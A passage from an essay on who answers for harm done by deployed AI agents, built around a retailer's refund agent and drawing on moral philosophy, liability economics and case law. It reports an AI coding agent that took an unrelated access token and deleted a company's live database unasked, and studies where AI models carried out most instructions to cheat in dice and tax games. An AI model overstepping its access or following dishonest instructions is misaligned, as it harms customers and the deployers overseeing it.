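Nyholm questions the assumption that autonomous systems act on their own. He accepts that an automated car is a limited kind of agent, because it pursues goals and follows rules. But it pursues other people's goals under their authority, and somebody can stop it or change its software. He therefore treats the car and its human supervisors as collaborators, with the humans in charge.

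Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work. The adult started the robbery, supervises it and would give new orders if necessary, so Nyholm thinks the adult is clearly the one who should answer for it. Similarly, we can infer little about how much blame the retailer deserves from the fact that its refund agent does nearly all the work. Unpredictability is not an excuse by itself either. Someone who knowingly uses a dangerous machine controlled by a randomising program is responsible for the damage because they knew they couldn't predict what it would do.

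Nyholm suggests several questions for finding the responsible humans. Who supervises the system? Who can start it, take over or stop it? Whose preferences does it follow? Who is best placed to watch what it does? Who understands, at least in outline, how it works?

At level 4, most of Nyholm's grounds for holding someone responsible for the refund agent apply to the retailer, though the software company probably understands the agent better. At level 5, the retailer supervises the agent much less closely because no clerk approves the large refunds. But the retailer, rather than the software company, still writes the returns policy, reads the log and can switch the agent off. Raising the autonomy level therefore weakens one of Nyholm's grounds for holding the retailer responsible and leaves the others much as they were.

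Some critics of this approach doubt that present systems have the capacities needed to collaborate with people, and would treat them as instruments. The retailer's responsibility would be much the same, since people are also responsible for how they use instruments. A more serious problem is that supervision can exist in name only. An employee who reads the log at 9 a.m. cannot stop a payment that left at 3 a.m. Blaming that employee could create what researchers call a moral crumple zone, in which someone with little real control takes the blame for a machine's failure. The retailer is a better candidate for blame because it designed the arrangement.

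Nyholm admits that there could be gaps in responsibility if people lost control of a system and could not turn it off. This matters for the few products on the market that Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop. But if a retailer buys such a product without asking how to stop it, the blame can be traced to that choice too.

### Sharing blame

People who write about "shifting" responsibility from the deployer to the developer often seem to assume that the total is fixed, so that if the developer of a highly autonomous system deserves more blame, the deployer must deserve less. Compensation does work this way. If the customer lost $400 and the software company pays $300, the retailer has only $100 left to pay.

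Some philosophers deny that blame works the same way. Suppose the retailer switches its agent to level 5 without testing it, and a faulty update makes the agent refuse valid claims. The software company may have written the update carelessly, or it may have taken every reasonable precaution and still missed the fault. The company deserves blame only if it was careless, but the retailer did the same careless thing, with the same knowledge, in either case. It would be odd if the retailer became less blameworthy because the company had been careless too.

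Another party's conduct can still indirectly affect how much blame a deployer deserves. If the software company hid bad test results, the retailer has a better excuse, because it didn't know about the danger. The excuse would be equally good if the results had burned in an office fire, because it depends on the retailer's ignorance rather than the company's guilt. So even if developers deserve more blame for more autonomous systems, it doesn't follow that deployers deserve less.

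### A measure of responsibility

Computer scientists have tried to define more precisely how responsible one person is for an outcome that depends on several people. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) starts from a problem with the usual test for causation, under which an action causes an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote changed the result, so by this test none of the voters caused the victory.

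Their solution is to count how many other things would have to change before one person's act became decisive. If k is the smallest number of such changes, then

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

An act that didn't cause the outcome scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five of the other voters would have to switch sides to make it 6–5, and each remaining vote for the winner would then be decisive. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, k would be 0 and each of the six winning voters would score 1.

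The same calculation applies to a refund error. Suppose a fraudster claims $400 with a forged courier notice, the agent accepts it, and the retailer has recently dropped a second check, in which a clerk approved large refunds. If the clerk would have spotted the forgery, the loss depended directly on the retailer's decision to drop the check, so that decision scores 1. If the forgery would have fooled the clerk too, restoring the check would not have been enough to prevent the loss. The clerk would also have had to recognise the forgery, so k is 1 and the decision scores 1/2, although the retailer made the same move from level 4 to level 5 in both cases.

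Two agents at the same level can also produce different scores. Say the retailer has no clerk but relies on two automatic fraud filters, and both fail. If either filter alone could have blocked the payment, repairing one would have prevented the loss, so each failure scores 1. If the system blocks a payment only when both filters flag it, both needed repair, so each failure scores 1/2.

| What went wrong | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility |
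|---|---|---|
| The retailer dropped a clerk's check that would have caught the fraud | 0 | 1 |
| The retailer dropped a clerk's check that would have missed the fraud | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two filters failed, and either could have blocked the payment alone | 0 | 1 for each failure |
| Two filters failed, and only both together could have blocked the payment | 1 | 1/2 for each failure |

The formula doesn't include the autonomy level. That level shows whether a clerk approves payments, but the score depends on whether the clerk would have noticed anything wrong and on how the other checks combine.

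Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should expect, on average, given what they believed before they acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but if each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any rifle, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

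Suppose the retailer is certain that a forged notice will fool its agent, and thinks that a clerk would catch four out of five forgeries. Its degree of blame for dropping the check is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9. If the clerk was so overworked that they would catch only one in five, the figure is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.6. It seems right that dropping a poor check is less serious than dropping a good one, although the retailer might also deserve blame for overworking the clerk.

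The degree of blame depends on whose beliefs go into the calculation. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero if the calculation uses what the doctor actually believed, and high if it uses what the doctor should have known. Similarly, a retailer that never tested its agent may sincerely believe that nobody could fool the agent. Unless the calculation uses what a careful retailer would have believed, the failure to test would excuse the retailer.

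The score also depends on which changes one treats as possible. If no human could have recognised the forgery, one might treat the clerk's failure as a fixed fact. Dropping the check would then no longer count as a cause of the loss, and its score would fall from 1/2 to 0. Halpern's later paper *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) has a similar example in which one voter has a single vote and another controls 1,000. If the model lets the larger voter split those votes between the candidates, the voter with one vote gets a degree of responsibility of 1/2, which seems high for one vote in 1,001.

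People also disagree, more fundamentally, about what the number should measure. Suppose two people throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once. If one rock is enough to break it, Chockler and Halpern give each thrower 1/2, and if it takes two, each gets 1. One could easily argue the opposite, because each thrower did everything needed to break the bottle in the first case and only part of it in the second. Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, argues that the leading theories of causation cannot capture the causal differences that matter when we judge people morally. Chockler and Halpern's measure leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The measure helps show what the retailer's decision changed, but it cannot settle how much blame the retailer deserves.

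### When nobody deserves blame

Suppose the retailer tested its agent properly, checked its decisions every week and set sensible limits, and the software company was equally careful. The agent still refuses one valid claim for a reason nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Tracing the refusal back to earlier choices reveals no carelessness, and the supervisors did their job, so there is a real gap in blame for this refusal.

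This may not be a problem. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) cites Simpson and Müller's point that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame. People accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI. Engineers know roughly how to test a bridge, but a retailer has no comparable standard for how many old requests to test its system on or how often to read the log, so it will often be hard to tell whether the retailer was careless or unlucky.

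Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A choice is tragic when something morally important is lost whatever a person decides. People can pretend that such a choice isn't tragic, hand it to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the psychological burden. Danaher argues that handing it to a machine is less burdensome than handing it to another person, but only if we accept that nobody will be fully responsible for the result. For example, a hospital with one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it might spare its doctors the choice by leaving it to a machine.

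This is a good reason not to blame the doctors, but a weaker reason not to blame the hospital, which still chose the system and approved its criteria. It also doesn't apply to most commercial uses of AI. A retailer deciding whether to refund a broken lamp doesn't face a tragic choice, since it either owes the money or doesn't. In earlier work that Nyholm summarises, Danaher also described a drawback of such gaps, which is that people who suffer harm want to see someone punished and there may be no suitable person to punish.

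How serious a responsibility gap seems may depend on what one thinks responsibility is for. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the dispute to an older one about "reactive attitudes", feelings such as resentment and gratitude that people have in response to each other's conduct. If responsibility is mainly about who deserves resentment, the customer whose refund the careful retailer refused has nobody to resent. But the customer may mostly want an explanation and the $400, and the retailer can provide both even if it did nothing blameworthy.

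### Other kinds of responsibility

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps that people often treat as one. Only the "culpability gap", which Matthias and Sparrow also describe, concerns blame. It can arise without learning machines, for instance in a large bureaucracy where many people each contribute a little to a bad decision.

A "moral accountability gap" arises when people cannot explain their decisions to each other, usually because they don't understand the system they are using. This can happen at any autonomy level. A clerk who accepts a level 1 agent's suggestion may be no better able to explain it than a colleague who reads about a level 5 agent's refusal the next morning. A "public accountability gap" arises when public bodies cannot explain their decisions to citizens, often because a private company wrote the software. A city office that refunds parking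 fines could have this problem even if an official approved every payment.

The last gap is in "active responsibility", people's duty to prevent harm and promote shared values before anything goes wrong. People fail in this duty because they don't recognise it, or lack the training or motivation to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's examples include managers who see only a system's technical benefits. More autonomy doesn't excuse this failure, because the manager fully controls whether to test the agent and how closely to watch it.

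The argument from lost control therefore applies to blame for a particular act, such as the refusal at 3 a.m. The retailer is still a cause of the refusal, since the agent would not have handled the claim if the retailer had not deployed it. The argument also doesn't settle who should pay. Chockler and Halpern note that in American law a defendant's responsibility doesn't necessarily shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury, and a victim can sometimes recover the whole loss from whichever of them has money. A legislature could also impose strict liability, perhaps to encourage other deployers to be careful.

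The retailer may even be more to blame for its own decisions when the autonomy level is higher. At level 4, skipping the tests might do little damage, because the clerk would catch many of the expensive mistakes. At level 5, the tests may be the last chance to catch them before customers lose money, so skipping them is worse.

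## Would making deployers answer for more at higher levels prevent more harm?

Whether or not a deployer is to blame, making it liable can help prevent harm. A retailer that expects to pay for its refund agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them. Economists who study accident law judge liability rules largely by this effect. They would ask whether the retailer would make better decisions about supervising its agent if the retailer's liability rose, fell, or stayed the same as the agent's autonomy level increased.

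### Driving carefully and driving less

A driver can reduce the danger to pedestrians by driving more carefully or by driving less. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, calls the first care and the second the level of activity, and shows that the two kinds of liability affect them differently.

Suppose drivers always take as much care as the courts require, but still hit someone occasionally. Under a negligence rule they pay nothing for these accidents, so when they decide whether to go out they think only about what the trip is worth to them. Some will go for a drive "on a mere whim", even if the expected harm to pedestrians is greater than the pleasure of the trip. Under strict liability they pay for every accident they cause, so they still have a reason to be careful and also a reason to stay at home when the trip isn't worth the risk.

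Shavell puts this in a short formula. Let x be how carefully someone drives, y how much they drive, and l(x) the expected harm per mile at that level of care. If a(x, y) is what the driving is worth to the driver after the cost of taking care, the net benefit to everyone is

W = a(x, y) − y · l(x)

Under strict liability, the driver pays for the expected harm, y · l(x), so the driver's best choice also maximizes W. Under negligence, a driver who meets the required standard of care pays none of it. That driver keeps driving until another mile is worth nothing to them, but should stop once another mile is worth less to them than the harm it is likely to cause.

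The same thing happens in business. If careful taxi drivers never pay for their accidents, competition keeps the cost of those accidents out of fares, and people take too many taxis. Strict liability raises fares and reduces the number of rides. As Shavell explains at the start, the model leaves out legal costs, people's dislike of risk, and fairness between rich and poor, so it isn't enough on its own to decide which rule a country should adopt.

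### Is the autonomy level a matter of care?

Removing a clerk who approves large refunds looks like taking less care, but it also lets the retailer do more. A clerk can read only a limited number of cases a day, while an unsupervised agent can handle as many as arrive, and the retailer may soon let it settle complaints about late deliveries too. As the agent handles more cases, it makes more errors, even if its error rate stays the same.

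Shavell's closing comments suggest a way to classify the choice. The level of activity is a problem under negligence only because courts leave it out when they decide whether someone took enough care, and anything else they leave out is a problem for the same reason. Shavell's example is research into safer technology, which firms will do too little of if courts never ask about it.

The answer depends on how courts judge whether the retailer took reasonable care. If they ask only whether it tested its agent, gave it clear instructions and corrected known faults, the retailer could do all this, run the agent at level 5, and pay nothing for the additional mistakes. The autonomy level would then be like the number of miles someone drives, which affects how much harm occurs but not whether the driving was careful. If courts also ask whether a clerk should have approved the payment, the choice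 of level becomes part of reasonable care, and negligence law can address it.

Courts don't tell people how many miles to drive, since they would need to know far too much about each person's life. An approval setting is much easier to judge. The software records whether it was on, and a court can compare the approving clerk's wages with the harm the clerk would have prevented. American judges have long made such comparisons, and *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998) traces their explicit use of costs and benefits to Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* A court would have more trouble deciding how many kinds of decision a retailer should hand over to an agent.

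*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes making supervision part of the standard of care. A developer would have taken reasonable care only if its agent had certain built-in features, such as explicit approval for risky steps, spending caps, previews of the agent's next actions, and reliable logs. This standard is mainly for developers, and it wouldn't achieve much if the retailer could switch off the approvals without liability. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites an Australian case, *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones*, for the principle that the law requires more care when the danger is greater. Under that principle, a retailer whose agent was more dangerous at level 5 would already have to take more precautions there, without any special rule about autonomy levels.

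### The refund agent's monthly bill

Suppose the clerk who approves the agent's payments costs the retailer $8,000 a month. With the clerk, the agent's mistakes do an average of $2,000 of harm to customers each month, mostly by sending money and personal details to the wrong people. Without the clerk, they do $15,000. (These figures leave out refunds the retailer wrongly refuses, because it keeps that money and still owes it.) The total cost to the retailer and its customers is therefore $10,000 with approval and $15,000 without, so the clerk is worth keeping.

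Under a falling rule, the retailer would bear 80% of the harm with approval but only 20% without it. With the clerk, it would pay $8,000 in wages and $1,600 for harm, a total of $9,600. Without the clerk, it would pay $3,000. The retailer would drop approval to save $6,600 a month, although the total cost would rise by $5,000. The harm borne by others would rise from $400 to $12,000.

The incentive is strong enough that the retailer would still dismiss the clerk if unsupervised mistakes did $47,000 of harm a month, because it would bear only 20% of that, or $9,400.

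Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears part of the cost. Insurance can create the same problem, but an ordinary policy covers careful and careless drivers alike. This falling rule gives the retailer the larger discount only if it removes the safeguard, which is the danger Smakman and Soder warned about.

If the retailer is instead fully liable whether or not a clerk approves the payments, it pays $10,000 with approval and $15,000 without. These equal the total costs, so it keeps the clerk. This is a flat rule because the retailer's share of liability is 100% in both cases, but the amount it owes for harm still rises from $2,000 to $15,000 without the clerk. A deployer under a flat rule therefore already answers for more at higher autonomy levels whenever systems at those levels do more harm, and no one has to determine the level to apply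 the rule.

In this example, any flat share above about 62% would give the retailer a financial reason to keep the clerk. A negligence rule would too, if the court treated approval as part of reasonable care. The retailer would then pay $15,000 if it didn't keep the clerk and $8,000 if it did, in which case customers would bear the remaining $2,000 of harm.

Without these rules, customers probably wouldn't solve the problem by avoiding shops with careless agents. Shavell considers a similar case, food poisoning at restaurants. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, a dirty kitchen loses business even if it never has to pay anyone. But if they know only the average risk, a restaurant gains nothing by being cleaner than its rivals. Online shoppers are much more like the diners who know only the average, because they can't see whether a clerk checks the agent's payments, and few would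 think to ask before buying a lamp.

### When nobody traces the harm

Full liability stops working if many victims never claim. If the agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, the customer may never find out how a fraudster got it. Other victims may decide that a small loss isn't worth the trouble of claiming.

If people trace only half of the harm to the retailer, a fully liable retailer pays $9,000 with approval ($8,000 for the clerk and $1,000 in claims) and $7,500 in claims without it. The retailer therefore drops the clerk, and the total cost rises to $15,000 again.

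A rule that increases liability with autonomy can correct this. Suppose the retailer must pay 150% of the harm that people trace to an unsupervised agent, and the usual 100% for a supervised one. It now pays $9,000 with approval and $11,250 without, so it keeps the clerk. Punitive damages also make someone pay more than the victim lost, and *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* includes them among the rules it analyses.

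The same charge can also do damage. Suppose the agent improves until its unsupervised mistakes do only $8,000 of harm, and people trace all of it. The retailer should then dismiss the clerk, which would reduce the total cost from $10,000 to $8,000. But with the 150% charge it would pay $12,000 for unsupervised operation, so it keeps paying the clerk $8,000 a month to prevent $6,000 of harm. As agents improve, a 150% charge set by a legislature could become much too high within a year. *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons, 2025) argues more broadly that heavier penalties for using AI would discourage adoption and favour large firms over start-ups and nonprofits.

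| Liability rule | Retailer pays with approval | Retailer pays without approval | Retailer's choice | Cheaper choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% with approval, 20% without; all harm traced | $9,600 | $3,000 | Drop approval | Keep approval |
| 100% at both levels; all harm traced | $10,000 | $15,000 | Keep approval | Keep approval |
| 100% at both levels; half of harm traced | $9,000 | $7,500 | Drop approval | Keep approval |
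| 100% with approval, 150% without; half of harm traced | $9,000 | $11,250 | Keep approval | Keep approval |
| 200% at both levels; half of harm traced | $10,000 | $15,000 | Keep approval | Keep approval |
| 100% with approval, 150% without; all harm traced, but unsupervised harm is only $8,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 | Keep approval | Drop approval |

The flat 200% rule in the table does better than the 150% charge. If half of the harm goes untraced at both levels, doubling the damages at both exactly makes up for the missing claims. The retailer would keep the clerk when unsupervised harm was $15,000 and dismiss the clerk when it was $8,000, and both choices would be right.

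Making deployers bear a larger share of responsibility at higher levels therefore makes sense mainly if harm is harder to trace at those levels. It might be, because no clerk remembers the case. But harm might also be easier to trace, since an agent that works alone can record everything it does, whereas a clerk who glances at a payment and presses "approve" leaves little evidence of what they noticed. The answer probably varies by product.

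### The cheapest way to prevent a mistake

In practice, both the retailer and the developer can do something about the harm. Lawyers and economists often approach such cases by looking for the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Manta, in *Best Cost Avoider*, traces the idea to a book by Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge. This party is made liable, even if it did nothing wrong, so that it will prevent the harm when prevention is worth the money.

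Calabresi later developed the idea with Jon Hirschoff in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). In a negligence case, the court decides whether a precaution was worthwhile. Under their approach to strict liability, the court only decides who was best placed to make that judgement, and leaves it to them. This is attractive in cases involving AI agents because courts know little about how to run them.

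The retailer is usually best placed to decide whether a clerk should approve refunds, because it controls the setting and knows what the clerk costs, how often customers complain and how a typical mistake affects them. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* (2024) similarly argues that a broker or investment adviser using a general-purpose model is far more likely than the model's developer to be able to prevent a breach of securities law cheaply.

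But developers can prevent some mistakes much more cheaply than deployers can. Suppose the agent misreads foreign postcodes, which causes $200 of harm a month at each of the 1,000 retailers that use it. The developer could fix this for $100,000, and the fix would pay for itself in about two weeks. No single retailer would spend $100,000 to prevent $200 of harm a month, even if it could change the software. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that a design change is often worthwhile because the developer makes it once and saves every user from having to be constantly careful. The same discussion treats malicious use differently, since people can easily avoid deliberately misusing a product.

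If retailers bear all the liability, the developer will fix the postcodes only if it fears losing customers. This is a good reason to keep developers liable too, but doing so creates a difficulty. Shavell proves that no ordinary liability rule can make both the injurer and the victim behave ideally when both affect the risk, because each would have to bear the whole loss. A developer and a deployer who share liability have much the same problem. If the law splits the harm equally between them, the retailer in the example pays $9,000 with the clerk and $7,500 without, so it dismisses the clerk.

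It would be better to divide liability by the kind of mistake, so that the developer is liable for the postcode fault and the retailer for payments that a clerk would have stopped. A court won't always be able to tell these mistakes apart. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that uncertainty about the court's decision also leads both parties to take too little care. When neither knows which of them could prevent the accident more cheaply, neither can predict whom the court will hold liable. Each party's care protects both of them, so each relies partly on the other.

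### Passing the cost back to the retailer

Someone who favours a falling rule might reply that it doesn't matter whom the law makes pay first. If developers had to pay for most of the harm that unsupervised agents do, they would raise their prices and retailers would end up paying anyway, as with the taxi fares in Shavell's example.

The reply is correct if the developer charges each retailer according to the risk that retailer creates. Suppose the developer bears whatever the retailer doesn't under the falling rule, which is $400 a month with approval and $12,000 without. If the developer adds these sums to its fees, the retailer pays a total of $10,000 with approval and $15,000 without, so it keeps the clerk, as it would under full liability.

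Now suppose the developer charges everyone the same. If half of its customers keep their clerks, its average liability is $6,200 per retailer, so it adds $6,200 to every subscription. A retailer with a clerk pays $15,800, and one without pays $9,200. Since the fee is the same either way, it gives retailers no reason to keep a clerk. As more of them drop their clerks, the fee rises towards $12,000, and they all end up paying $15,000 for a service that could have cost them $10,000.

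Shavell describes a version of this problem with lawn mowers. If manufacturers pay for accidents, the price of a mower will reflect the average danger, so people will buy the right number of mowers. But once people own a mower, using it more adds nothing to what they pay for accidents, so they'll mow too often. A fixed subscription to an AI agent works the same way, because the price doesn't rise with use.

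A developer that hosts the agent can see whether approval is switched on, so it could charge more when approval is off. It would have more trouble finding out whether the clerk reads the cases. The retailer knows whether the clerk does and the developer doesn't, which is one reason to doubt that bargaining alone will lead them to the best arrangement.

Logue argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that the developer's price should include the cost of physical injuries under certain conditions, including that the remaining risk is insurable. But Logue reaches a different conclusion about financial and legal AI, whose mistakes look more like the refund agent's.

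### Who profits from the risk?

The economic argument treats liability as a way to change behaviour. A simpler argument, based on fairness, is that people who profit from a risk should pay for the harm it causes. The retailer saves $8,000 a month by dismissing the clerk, while its customers suffer another $13,000 of harm. It seems unfair for the retailer to keep the savings and leave its customers with the losses.

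Commentary on the Restatement, an influential summary of US law, supports a version of this idea, in which the loss falls on the manufacturer who "created the risk and reaped the profit". This is a reason to place losses on the developer as well as the retailer, since both make money from the agent. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) describes a related approach that compares the risks the two sides impose on each other. Two motorists on the same road endanger each other about equally. The refund agent puts customers' money and privacy at risk, while customers, apart from fraudsters, pose no comparable risk to the retailer.

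Customers may also benefit, since the agent answers them at 3 a.m. and competition may turn some of the retailer's savings into lower prices. But most of the customers who pay less are not the ones whose bank details went to a stranger, so it still seems fair to spread the cost through the price.

The argument from profit supports full liability at every level rather than a larger share at higher levels. The retailer also profits from its agent at level 1, and paying for all the harm at level 5 already takes away what it gained at its customers' expense. Charging it 150% of the harm would need another justification, such as that some harm is never traced to it.

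Shavell observes that traditional strict liability, for keeping wild animals or doing extremely dangerous work, tends to apply when an injurer does something distinctive and risky to people who are going about their normal lives. A customer asking a shop for a refund is going about normal life, but running a refund agent is less obviously dangerous, and it is becoming less distinctive as more shops do it. American courts generally require an activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous before they apply strict liability to it. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that they shouldn't require it to be uncommon. That requirement seems especially odd for AI agents, because it would relax the rule for unsupervised agents just as they became common enough to do a lot of harm.

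### Choosing to rely on an agent

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, applies this kind of economic reasoning to agents and looks particularly at who chose to use them. A doctor who uses an AI system to read scans could have read them without it, and the patient may not know the system exists. Herbosch calls the doctor's choice voluntary reliance.

When an agent harms its own deployer, there is a case for leaving the loss with the deployer, who can decide how far to trust the agent and what to check, provided the developer explains what it can and can't do. But developers can't fully predict their own systems, so they can't give complete information. Herbosch therefore favours making the developer of a very complex system strictly liable even to its deployer, but reducing that liability if the deployer was careless.

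The patient is in a different position, because someone who doesn't know about an agent can't protect themselves from it. Making such victims bear the harm would do nothing to prevent it. Herbosch concludes that they should have a claim against both the developer and the deployer.

Herbosch rejects strict liability for deployers as too inflexible, and proposes that their duty of care should rise as they become better able to make an informed choice. If a deployer has all the relevant information and the case is simple, its position would closely resemble strict liability. The duty would depend on the deployer's information instead of the agent's autonomy level. A retailer that has run its agent at level 5 for a year and kept good records may know far more about the agent's error rate than one that started at level 2 last week. If so, it would face the stricter duty.

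This seems a sensible way to judge negligence, but if knowing more increases its liability, a retailer may prefer not to find out how often its agent is wrong. A court could avoid this by asking what a careful retailer would have found out. Herbosch is also inconsistent about strict liability, at one point calling it necessary for both developers and deployers but later rejecting it for deployers. In the refund example, full liability leads the retailer to the right decision without anyone having to establish what it knew, which is a point in favour of strict liability for deployers.

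Agents can also benefit people who don't pay for them. A developer may learn from one accident how to prevent many others, and a system that helps discover drugs may benefit future patients while its errors harm present ones. If developers and deployers pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit, they may use agents too little. Herbosch considers reducing their liability, or having society bear some of the cost through insurance schemes or subsidies. A subsidy looks better, because a retailer that paid for only half the harm would dismiss its clerk, whereas a subsidy that was the same with or without approval wouldn't affect whether it kept the clerk.

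### Cheating through a machine

All these calculations assume that the retailer wants to save money and doesn't otherwise care about its customers. Most people also dislike being dishonest, which gives them a reason to behave well even when nobody will make them pay. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether delegating to a machine weakens this reason (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025).

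In the first of their main studies, 597 people in the United States saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, up to six cents a roll. They could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had seen. One group reported the rolls themselves. The researchers had the others instruct a machine to report for them, in one of three ways. Some participants wrote an explicit rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2". Some chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from. The rest set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

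About 95% of participants who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who delegated with explicit rules, 50% with examples and 15% with the dial. A second study let its 801 participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar to those in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues think people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to spell out what they want. Setting a dial towards profit feels less like lying than writing "if the die shows 1, report 6". The comparison is imperfect because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and someone might pick a middle setting without thinking of it as cheating. But the main findings held when the researchers looked at the reported numbers instead.

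In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human and for an AI agent. They were not significantly more likely to ask the AI to cheat than the human. Across this study and a similar one about evading tax, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. The AI models carried out about 95% of them in the dice game and about 60% in the tax game. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now far out of date, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current agents behave. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced the cheating considerably.

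A retailer has more to gain from dishonesty than the participants did, because it keeps the $400 whenever its agent refuses a valid refund. A manager who would never tell a clerk to cheat customers might tell an agent to "keep refund costs down". A clerk might also refuse a dishonest order, but moving the agent to level 5 takes the clerk out of the decision.

The experiments suggest that delegation can weaken people's moral reasons for restraint. A rule that reduced deployers' liability as autonomy increased would weaken their financial reasons too. However, nobody had to pay for cheating in any of the conditions, so the experiments don't test liability or measure moral hazard in the strict sense.

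The researchers also did not vary the autonomy level in Feng and colleagues' sense. The machine sent its reports without anyone's approval in both conditions, yet honesty fell from 75% with explicit rules to 15% with a dial. Two refund agents at level 5 could differ in the same way if one had a detailed returns policy and the other had only a savings target. A rule based on the level alone would treat their deployers alike.

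Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made people behave better in a game where group members must together contribute enough money to avoid a likely loss for everyone. This may be because players in that game also suffer if their agents are selfish, whereas a cheat in the dice game loses nothing. A retailer that pays for its agent's mistakes, instead of leaving most of the cost to others, is closer to the position of the group game's players than to that of the dice game's cheat.

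## What does the law say when a deployer pleads that the system acted on its own?

Suppose the refund agent emails a customer's address and bank details to a stranger. When the customer complains, the retailer replies that the agent acted on its own and nobody at the company made the decision. Hardly any business has tried this argument in court, and California's legislature and several UK regulators have already rejected it. Long before AI, courts had to decide whether people were liable for what their employees, builders and dogs did, and the answer was different for each.

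### Employees

An employer is generally liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised that person carefully. This holds however much the employee decides alone.

English courts once thought that an employee's independence affected the employer's liability. In *Hillyer v St Bartholomew's Hospital* (1909), the Court of Appeal held that a hospital was not liable for its staff's professional mistakes in the operating theatre, where its governors had no power to direct them. The hospital could be liable for a nurse's administrative slip but not for a mistake that involved professional judgement, so in effect its responsibility fell as its staff's autonomy rose. The same court had abandoned this rule by 1951, when it decided *Cassidy v Ministry of Health*. Lord Justice Denning reasoned that employers often know too little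 to control how skilled staff work, but are liable because they chose the staff for the task and can dismiss them.

That reasoning fits the retailer well. At level 5, nobody there can direct how the agent reads each message, but the retailer chose the agent, gave it the job and can switch it off.

Employers do have one defence, which is that the employee was acting outside the job. If a delivery driver takes the van on a private trip and has an accident, the employer usually doesn't pay, because the driver was on "a frolic of his own", as an English judge put it in 1834. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a California bill on AI defences by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, asks whether the owners of "rogue AI" will similarly argue that the system went outside its duties.

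This argument should rarely work, because software has no personal business to pursue apart from the work it is given. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, the agent hit a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. Nobody had asked it to do this, but it was trying to continue its work. Employers have been liable for unauthorized acts done in the course of work since at least 1862, when an English court made a bus company pay after its driver blocked a rival's bus, even though the company had expressly forbidden this.

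A harder problem is deciding what counts as a wrong by software, since an employer is liable only if the employee commits a wrong. A court could ask whether a clerk who did the same thing would have been careless. A clerk who sent bank details to an unknown address would have been careless. But if the stranger had imitated the customer so well that a careful clerk would also have sent the details, the retailer would have no wrong to answer for.

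Some countries are also less strict with employers. Under Article 715 of Japan's Civil Code, employers are not liable if they took reasonable care in choosing the employee and supervising the work, although Japanese courts rarely accept this defense. If such a rule applied to AI agents, the autonomy level would matter, because a retailer that had switched off the clerk's approval would find it harder to show that it had supervised the work properly.

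### Independent contractors

Someone who hires an independent contractor, such as a builder, usually doesn't have to pay for the contractor's wrongs. The traditional explanation is that the client orders a result and the contractor decides how to produce it. This is the closest the older law comes to a falling rule, because the contractor's independence relieves the client of liability.

The exceptions to this rule are so broad that a Minnesota court remarked in 1937 that the rule was important mainly as a preamble to the list of them. Clients are liable if they were careless in choosing the contractor, such as by hiring a roofer they knew was incompetent. They can be liable if the work is especially dangerous, such as blasting. And some duties stay with a person whoever does the work. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that an education authority owed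 a duty of this kind to a pupil who was badly hurt in a school swimming lesson, even though an outside contractor had supplied the teacher and lifeguard.

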